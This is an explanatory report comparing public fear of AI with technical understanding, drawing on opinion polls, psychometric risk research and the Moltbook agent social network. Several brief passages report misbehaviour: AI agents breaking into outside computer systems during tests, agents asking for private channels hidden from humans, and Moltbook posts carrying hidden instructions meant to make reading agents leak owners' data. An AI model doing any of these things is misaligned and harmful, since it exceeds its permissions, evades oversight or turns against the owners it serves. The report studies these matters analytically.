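# Public Fear of Advanced AI and Technical Understanding of What AI Systems Do

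## What would show that fear exceeds understanding

Many people in the United States and Britain worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will take their work, escape human control or even end human life. Very few of them have built or studied an AI system, so a popular explanation is that they fear AI because they do not know how it works, and would fear it less if they did. Some events seem to support this. In November 2026 air traffic control, Microsoft's office software and several Apple services failed within days of one another. *Tech Paranoia Intensifies After Outages Roil Public Trust* (Stone, Gallagher and Robertson, 2026) reported that rumours of an attack spread online, although the stated causes were ordinary faults.

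The explanation is hard to test because pollsters often measure worry but seldom measure knowledge, and they use different units for the two. Knowing what there is to understand about AI systems would also help.

### Models and agents

Programmers write ordinary software as rules. A bank's program might contain a line that blocks any withdrawal larger than the balance. If the program starts blocking the wrong withdrawals, an engineer can find the faulty line, though the search may take weeks, then correct it and explain to the customer what happened.

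An AI model's behaviour comes from numbers, often many billions of them, that a training process has adjusted. The kind of model behind a chatbot converts text into numbers, combines those with its own stored numbers in a very long calculation, and produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training uses the same calculation on enormous quantities of existing text. A computer compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, then shifts the stored numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training reinforce answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem.

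Engineers write the procedure that trains a model and know it exactly, but no one writes the resulting behaviour. When a model gives a harmful answer, engineers can test it, retrain it or try to work out what particular groups of its numbers do, though this last effort has only partly succeeded. "Understanding AI" can therefore mean knowing how companies make and run a model, which a layperson can learn in an afternoon, or knowing why a given model did what it did, which specialists often cannot explain.

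A model on its own only outputs text or other data. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take a series of actions on computers towards a goal. It works in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website loads slowly. The model proposes an action, such as a command to read the server's log. A separate, ordinary program runs the command and returns the result to the model as text. The model then proposes another action based on that result, perhaps a change to a settings file, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a final report or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

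What an agent can do depends at least as much on that outer program as on the model. The program determines which commands the agent can run, whose passwords it can use, and whether a person must approve its actions. An agent that can only read one folder cannot delete a database, whatever the model outputs. If an agent has wide access and no human check, it may take hundreds of steps before anyone opens the log. Much of what someone needs to know to judge the danger of a particular agent is therefore about its permissions and supervision.

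### Three comparisons that have an answer

Fear and understanding have no common unit. If 73% of adults report concern and the average adult answers 60% of the questions in an AI quiz correctly, the 13-point difference means nothing. The claim that fear exceeds understanding has to be restated in a form that can be tested, and three comparisons can do that.

One test compares the cause people believe in with the cause investigators later establish. After a computer failure, engineers can carry out a root cause analysis, which traces the failure back to the faults that started it, regardless of how people feel about it. Stone and colleagues report that US air traffic had its worst weekend in decades after a contractor tried to replace old copper wire at a site in Arkansas and a router overwhelmed others on the network with connection requests. Some viral posts blamed the run of failures on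 a coordinated attack by a foreign, or extraterrestrial, government. That gap is wide, but viral posts are not a representative sample of the public, so the comparison needs polls on what people believed at the time. It also needs to account for timing, because someone who suspects an attack in the first hour has little information, while someone who still suspects one after an investigation is published may understand the explanation but distrust whoever gave it.

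Another approach is to compare the risk people perceive with informed estimates of it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports what people in Britain guessed when asked what share of UK workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The median guess was 35%, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is 70%. If fear simply exceeded understanding, we would expect the guess to be too high, but it was half the informed figure. However, "perform or enhance" includes jobs that AI makes easier, so the public did not necessarily underestimate job losses. This method also works only where an informed estimate exists. Experts disagree widely about the risk of human extinction, so there is no agreed figure against which to measure the public's fear of it.

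Another test is whether fear falls as knowledge rises. If ignorance produces the fear, people with more AI literacy, meaning tested knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can do, should be less afraid. Many pollsters instead ask people how much they know, and the answers can point the other way. In YouGov data from late 2024 that MarketingProfs summarised, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. But what people say about their own knowledge is weak evidence of what they know. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a mismatch between how much Americans know about AI and how much they think they know.

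*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey literature mainly from North America and Europe, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. Even if surveys consistently found less fear among people who understand more, understanding might not be the cause. People who like technology are more likely to read about it, and liking it could also make them less afraid.

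These comparisons can give different results. A person may blame hackers for a faulty router, underestimate how many jobs AI affects, and still share some specialists' view of its long-term danger.

### How much concern there is

Most polls on AI measure opinion at a single point in time, and comparable figures over many years are rare, as Our World in Data notes in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*. The series from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, is therefore unusually useful. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results of all six waves.

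| Fieldwork | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in worry came between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over those months, the share giving the middle answer fell ten points and the share answering "more excited" fell five, so much of the net shift was from mixed feelings to worry. Pew's 2021 question was longer and gave examples of what AI programs do, but that difference in wording cannot explain the jump, which came later.

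Overall concern stayed level after 2023, but it moved in opposite directions in two age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Pew's latest survey ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. In July, AI companies began disclosing incidents in which their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, so Pew's results cannot reflect the public's reaction to them. Those incidents also cannot explain the concern Pew recorded, since half of American adults were already more concerned than excited about AI three years earlier.

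Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew, which asked a different question, found a plateau instead. In Gallup's data, the share calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. People became more confident in their knowledge of AI, but their opinion of it was no warmer in 2026 than in 2023.

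*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll from Quinnipiac University, came after the first disclosures about agents. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked what AI companies in the US should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Nearly eight in ten therefore wanted a slowdown or a conditional halt, and most of them chose the slowdown.

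King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over in April 2026, also before the disclosures. It is one of the few large studies to use the word "afraid" directly, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI (14% strongly and 27% somewhat). Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 22% thought it would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Yet 43% expected to use AI in future, against 26% who did not.

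### What the wording of a question separates

Dreksler and colleagues warn against reading 41%, 52% and 73% as three measurements of the same thing, taken in different places or months. People's opinions about something differ from their feelings about it, and neither translates directly into behavior. Results also depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when.

The best evidence on wording comes from comparing answers within a single survey, since differences between them can't be due to different respondents or dates. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens between March 31 and April 2 and let them tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these respondents, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". Later in the questionnaire, 45% said they were very (18%) or somewhat (27%) concerned that AI would cause the end of the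 human race. Since only 23% had ticked "scared", at least 22% of the sample were concerned about the end of the human race without calling themselves scared. This makes sense if many people use "somewhat concerned" for a possibility they dislike and would not rule out, rather than one they fear.

Headline writers readily replace "concerned" with "fear." *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) uses "fear" where Quinnipiac used "concerned." In YouGov's list, half as many respondents were "scared" as were "concerned."

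The answers a poll offers matter as much as the verb it uses. Texas Scorecard reported that in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These shares total more than 100%, so many people must have been both. Pew instead asks respondents to weigh one feeling against the other. Adding Pew's "equally both" to its "more concerned" gives 89%, fairly close to Quinnipiac's 80%. The 28-point gap between Quinnipiac's concerned share and Pew's "more concerned" share is therefore weak evidence of a difference in mood.

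Forced choices can also make a worry look less common than it is. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, 52% picked humans using AI to do harm and 33% picked autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so quoting the 33% alone would understate that worry.

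Belief that AI will cause catastrophe is a separate matter, and estimates of it vary widely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The polls differ in population and date, so wording can't explain the whole gap, but the vague phrase "somewhat likely" probably accounts for some of it.

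Jain's poll also shows that people may think extinction is likely without giving that belief much weight. Only 6% of the voters named AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters both thought extinction likely and left AI off that list. These voters may not believe their answer in the way they believe everyday facts, or they may believe it but see nothing to be done. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, though the two imply very different amounts of fear.

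People are also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In YouGov's April survey, 46% expected the effects on society to be negative, but 28% expected that for their own lives. King's College London found the same pattern among British workers, 69% of whom worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, while 38% worried about losing their own job to AI. Questions about policy measure fear even less directly. In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), but a person can think so because of electricity bills or school essays without being frightened.

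Even answers to a question about human extinction may reflect more than people's views of AI. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and 41% were concerned. That is close to the 45% who were concerned about AI a few weeks later. Some of the March respondents surely had AI in mind, but a general unease about technology would produce the same result.

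Politics has also affected people's answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. A loss of technical understanding among liberals alone is an unlikely explanation for this change.

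## Why unfamiliar risks that people cannot control are feared more

Something besides technical knowledge must affect how dangerous people think AI is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the more general question of why people fear some technologies so much more than the death toll seems to warrant. Their answer is that people who call something risky are usually considering more than the number of deaths, such as whether it could kill thousands at once and whether anyone could stop it.

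### From accident statistics to questionnaires

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society finds by trial and error an acceptable balance between benefit and accidental death, so past accident figures should show how much danger the public will accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that he concluded acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be about eight times as dangerous. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

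But accident figures only show which risks people have put up with, and those people may have had little choice or never known the danger. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group. The participants who judged risk gave the least risky of 30 activities and technologies a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk. Participants also rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales, each for a different quality of the danger.

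In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 risks had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The table shows the participants' average ratings for nuclear power and X-rays, which both carry a risk from radiation.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | X-rays |
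|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 |
| Immediate to delayed harm | 4.39 | 5.74 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 4.90 |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Accepted calmly to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.49 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 |

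Respondents rated the overall risk of nuclear power at 64 and that of X-rays at 20. Yet they thought scientists understood the two dangers about equally well, and that people exposed to X-rays knew slightly less about the risk than people exposed to nuclear power did. Their ratings of the two differed widely on catastrophe, dread and the chance of death.

Nuclear power also seemed mysterious in the 1970s. *Rating the Risks*, an early account of this research, reports that it scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, including being unknown and unfamiliar. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards for how unknown it seemed, but still second for overall risk, behind handguns. The two samples differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but people seem to have become used to nuclear power while still fearing it.

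### How nine ratings become two factors

Many of the nine scales overlap. For example, people who call a hazard involuntary tend to call it uncontrollable too. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, which replaces overlapping scales with a few combined ones.

The researchers first average the participants' ratings of each hazard on each scale, which gives a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of scales across the 30 hazards. A computer uses these correlations to find the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much of the difference between hazards as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each hazard's scores on the two sums determine its position on a map.

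In the 2013 data, two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the averaged ratings. The first, unknown risk, was higher for risks that were new, had delayed effects, and were poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed. The second, called dread risk or simply dread, was higher for risks that people dreaded, could not control, and saw as potentially catastrophic. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), among other papers, reported the factors in this form. In the original 1978 data, lack of control had been associated mainly with unknown risk.

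A hazard's position helps predict what people want done about it. Slovic and his co-authors found that dread mattered most to laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk judgments instead followed the expected number of deaths per year. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them 20th and seventh.

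That disagreement came from what laypeople imagined for a bad year. Their estimates of deaths in an average year were fairly close to the technical estimates. But *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

The evidence that unfamiliarity itself causes fear is weaker. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors to predict overall risk scores, dread raised the predicted score and unknown risk lowered it by about the same amount. The list of hazards probably explains part of this. Smoking, handguns and firefighting are old, well understood and deadly, while food colouring is obscure and fairly harmless. In a second calculation using all nine scales separately, newness raised the score, but unexpectedly, so did controllability. Thirty hazards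 are too few to separate nine overlapping scales with much confidence. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish risk researcher, reviewed several decades of work in 2006 and concluded that novelty matters little.

Fear of AI probably comes more from the belief that it could be catastrophic and uncontrollable than from its newness, although unfamiliarity matters more when something goes wrong.

### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

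The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania killed no one at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. It still led to stricter regulation, more expensive construction and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people had treated the accident as information about future accidents. They called this the accident's signal potential, now often called signal value.

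They tested the idea by asking 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. Five were of familiar kinds, including a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people and a meteorite that hits a stadium and kills 4,000. The others suggested a fault that could recur, such as a partial reactor meltdown that killed one person and a steering failure in a new model of car that killed three. The women's estimates of suffering and grief followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, how widely the news should spread and how much effort should go into prevention depended on how much the accident revealed about future danger, and had no relation to the number killed.

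In a second experiment, 78 students rated, for each of 30 hazards, how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two factors combined. Unknown risk adds little or nothing to people's everyday sense of danger, but it predicted how they would interpret an accident better than dread did.

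This reaction can be logical. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new technology fails badly once in 1,000 years and a 10% chance that it does so once in ten years. If it fails in its first year, the observer should now be about 92% sure that it is the more dangerous kind, because that kind is 100 times more likely to fail in a given year. The expected chance of failure rises from about 1% a year to 9%, whether or not anyone died. One more bus crash would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk from buses, because many thousands of crashes are already on record.

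This reasoning predicts strong reactions to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, even if the damage was slight. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, by contrast, was enormous, but its cause was fairly familiar, a faulty software update. People who are wrong about what caused an accident can reason soundly from it and still reach a false conclusion, as when someone wrongly blames an AI agent for a broken router.

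### When nobody agrees on the odds

Signal value concerns what people learn from an accident, but uncertainty about the odds can also trouble them before one happens. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people choose the first urn if drawing a red ball wins $100, and most still choose it if black wins instead.

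No belief about the second urn makes both choices sensible. A player who avoids it when red wins should think it holds fewer than 50 red balls and therefore more than 50 black ones, so the player should choose it when black wins. People dislike not knowing the odds, and economists call this ambiguity aversion. Economists can model this by assuming that people judge each bet by the worst odds they consider possible. If a player thinks the second urn could hold anything from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 there, compared with $50 at the first urn.

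Suppose all experts give one technology a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while half of them give another technology 1% and the other half 9%. The average estimate is the same, but a person who goes by the worst credible estimate will treat the second technology as nearly twice as dangerous. Experts disagree much more than this about whether AI could cause human extinction, so ambiguity aversion predicts more fear than their average estimate would produce. It also predicts that another reassuring expert will do little to reduce this fear, because the highest estimate remains. These predictions are tentative because, in experiments, people avoid unknown odds less consistently when they stand to lose something, as they would in a catastrophe, than when they stand to win.

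Ambiguity aversion may also help explain why many of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to halt work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. An evaluation narrows the range of credible estimates of how likely a system is to cause harm, even though it doesn't make the system safer by itself.

People can have good reason to distrust a precise, reassuring figure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who argued that reactors were so complex that the chance of a serious error in a safety analysis was far greater than the tiny accident probabilities the analysis produced. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it missed something and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and almost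 all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

### Applying the method to AI

AI was not among the 30 hazards in either the 1978 study or the 2013 one. The term "AI" covers several hazards that may belong in quite different places on the map. Slovic and colleagues saw the same difficulty with railways, where a single point stood for derailments, fires and collisions. Some features of AI suggest high scores on both factors: many people encounter it at work without having chosen to, its most feared effects are catastrophic and lie in the future, and even specialists understand it only in part. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to do so and can close the window.

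Philipp Brauner and colleagues dealt with this by dividing AI into 71 topics. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each participant rated 15 of them on six-point scales. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the general public with academic AI experts, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany with China. These studies borrow the rating method of the 1978 questionnaire, but participants rated perceived risk, benefit and overall value instead of its nine qualities. The results can show which uses of AI people consider dangerous, but not where AI falls on the map of dread and unknown risk.

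In another survey, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), participants rated their concern about 12 named AI risks from 1 to 5. They also rated the risk of ten specific applications and their own willingness to adopt each one. The survey included both kinds of question because people judge a concrete case differently from an abstract description. Most polls on AI include only the abstract kind.

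Perceived benefit may affect fear of AI as much as dread does. *Perception Gaps* cites research in which people tended to see useful technologies as safer. If that holds for AI, someone who finds a chatbot helpful may come to fear AI less without learning anything about how it works. Users probably also know more about AI than non-users, so if a survey found that they feared it less, researchers could easily attribute this to their knowledge when the cause was AI's usefulness to them.

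The link between benefit and risk is not universal, however. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relation between the two across their 30 hazards. This may be because people differ. A 1983 study by Tiemann and Tiemann, which Slovic and his co-authors describe, found that some respondents saw beneficial activities as low in risk, while others saw some activities as both very beneficial and risky. These patterns can cancel out when researchers average the two groups.

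### What averages hide

The main criticism of the psychometric model, as researchers call this approach, is that averaging can also create patterns. According to *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000), the model explains only around 20% of the variance in raw data, meaning the differences between individual answers. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the model's apparent success a "statistical illusion" that comes from using mean values.

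Figures from the model's own inventors illustrate the criticism best. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated with average perceived risk at 0.68. But when they checked, for each hazard separately, whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier, the correlation averaged only 0.19, and for nuclear power it was 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other, so dread accounted for 46% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards, but typically only about 4% of the differences between people judging the same hazard.

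Slovic and his co-authors had expected low figures because careless answers distort an individual's ratings but largely average out across a group, and because some people avoid the ends of a scale whatever they feel. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. They pointed to a study in which Gardner and colleagues deliberately recruited people with different opinions. Its 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, car wash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the familiar relationships reappeared.

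The dispute continued for decades. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accepted that averaging inflates the relationships. But they noted that most studies without averaging also asked why people differ rather than why hazards differ, so their weaker results could not be attributed entirely to the lack of averaging. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the factors could explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought.

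Averages across people are suitable evidence for why the public fears reactors more than X-rays, but poor evidence for why one person fears AI and a neighbour doesn't. The popular explanation that people fear AI because they do not understand it is partly a claim about such individual differences, and the model provides little support for that part.

Sjöberg also thinks the model leaves out an important motive. He found that adding a factor for "unnatural" risk improves the model considerably, and in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) he named tampering with nature as an important influence on whether people accept a technology. A person could similarly object to machines that imitate human conversation because they seem unnatural, without expecting a catastrophe.

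### Why the theory cannot show that fear is mistaken

The psychometric model explains how afraid people are, but it does not show that their fear is mistaken. Its ratings record how a hazard seems to people, so two hazards could share a position on the map even if one is a hundred times deadlier. A complete explanation of why people dread AI would therefore not settle whether AI is dangerous.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues wrote that public fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational". People knew that experts disagreed and had been wrong before, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils. The researchers thought vivid images of nuclear war could distort the public's judgment, but they also argued that experts can overlook ways a system might fail.

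In one experiment, researchers showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with several major causes missing, and asked what share of failures belonged under "all other problems". Participants gave that category far too small a share. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In another experiment, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

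Experience did not settle the argument over nuclear power either. Some people took Three Mile Island as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others thought it confirmed that the safety systems worked.

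## What people think AI systems do, and whether knowing more reduces fear

To learn whether misunderstanding makes people afraid of AI, researchers have to ask individuals what they think an AI system does, then check whether those who know more fear it less. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what they thought an AI system does, and later released all their data. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed the answers.

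| What a chatbot does when someone asks it a question | Share choosing this |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The 28% who chose guessing were right. That is a poor result, since picking at random among four options would give about 25%. Most people did have some idea in mind, though, because with random picking 45% would not have chosen the database and only 6% the hidden writer.

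The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Many more people, 86%, knew that chatbots are for writing text and answering questions. Using chatbots did not seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 27% knew that a chatbot guesses the next words, and 44% thought it used a database.

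### A database, a script or a person

A chatbot's model produces likely text whether or not its training included good information on the subject. If a user asks for three articles about an obscure river, it may output three plausible titles for articles that don't exist. People who picture a database will instead expect a chatbot to behave like a library catalogue, which returns a record if it has one and nothing if it doesn't. They will also expect a wrong answer to be an entry mistake that someone can correct.

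People have some reason to picture a database. Many chatbots can now search the web and compose an answer from the results, and Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that people use them mainly to look for information. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the public's metaphors for AI, one participant wrote that AI "sifts through all the info online".

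Mishra worries that this picture makes people trust chatbots too much. Only 51% in the Searchlight poll knew that an AI "hallucination" means made-up information, while 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind. However, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found more practical knowledge among 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025. In that survey, 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up. If both polls describe the same public, at least 19% of adults mistakenly believe that AI looks up its answers in a database but still know that those answers can be wrong.

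Believing that programmers wrote every response can make people calm for a different reason, because it implies that a chatbot can't do anything nobody intended. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of adults agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. The statement is true in that a model produces nothing until someone's program runs it. But an agent told to speed up a website chooses its own commands, and one of them may delete a file its user wanted to keep. People who believe that AI systems follow a script may not expect such an accident, and may suspect malice when one happens because they would assume somebody wrote the harmful step on purpose.

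Other people treat an AI system as a person with wishes. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most participants gave ChatGPT some chance of being conscious, and more frequent users tended to give it a higher chance. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI model could have experiences. A simpler mistake is to take whatever a chatbot outputs about its plans or feelings as a sincere report.

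This picture can make ordinary faults frightening. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computer science background or long experience of such models treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to give that answer, found it uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. This is the clearest support for the popular explanation, because the same output frightened only the people who had no way to explain it.

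People who picture AI as a person are partly right, however, because some AI agents do act without supervision, and they can cause harm without having wishes. In four experiments, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, had 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, able to feel, both, or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening than describing it as able to feel did. The description of feelings did more to convince participants that the AI had a mind and deserved moral consideration.

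### Moltbook and the secret language

Many people saw the AI agents on Moltbook as something like people. Moltbook is a social network that opened on January 28, 2026. Officially, only AI agents could post there, while humans could watch. Within days the site had debates about machine consciousness, a joke religion called Crustafarianism, manifestos against humanity and posts about private channels that humans could not read. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, collected some of the reactions. A science website reported a threatened "total purge" of humanity. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point when machine intelligence outgrows human control.

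Kahn attributes the agents' requests for private channels to the text their language models were trained on. That text included plenty of science fiction about scheming robots and forum threads in which people move to private messages, so such a request is a likely post on a forum for robots. Other agents then receive the post as part of their input, which makes similar posts more likely. Someone who thinks of an agent as a person would instead take the request to mean that it has something to hide.

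Evidence soon cast doubt on whether agents had written the most alarming posts. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 human owners were behind 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could easily post as agents. Fortune (2026) quoted a Wiz researcher who called the site "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Someone else traced three viral screenshots about private communication and found that two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist. Euronews (2026) reported that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had written a viral manifesto about the end of the "age of humans" because he thought it would be funny, though the only evidence for this is his own social media post.

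Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, which measures how much they vary, by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5 and 14 hours give a score above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

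Li classified 15% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous, 55% as under human influence and 30% as in between. Li then identified the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none was clearly autonomous. The talk of consciousness, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account with a middling score, but such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again. The agents wrote about "my human" because of instructions that the site gave them.

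Li's evidence is weaker than the title suggests. An irregular schedule suggests that someone prompted the agent, but the agent may still have composed the post. More than four-fifths of the accounts had posted too little to classify. Li's main check of the method is the shutdown, but the paper explains it in two contradictory ways. It says both that accounts under human control came back first because every agent needed a new login, and that autonomous agents came back first because they did not need one. The study makes it unlikely that agents started the viral themes unprompted, but it can't establish who wrote a given post. Even the posts that agents did write depended heavily on people, who set up the accounts and supplied the instructions. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called this "more puppetry than autonomy".

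Knowing how language models work was not enough to keep people from being misled by Moltbook. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla who knows a great deal about language models, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. Readers needed to know who could post from the accounts, and hardly anyone knew that in the first few days.

The site also posed a security risk unrelated to any robot uprising. Kahn cites an analysis in which 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to make any agent that read them act against its owner's interests, such as by leaking private data. Many of the agents had access to their owners' computers. The alarm over Moltbook was therefore partly about the wrong danger, though we can't tell from the headlines and viral posts how many people were alarmed.

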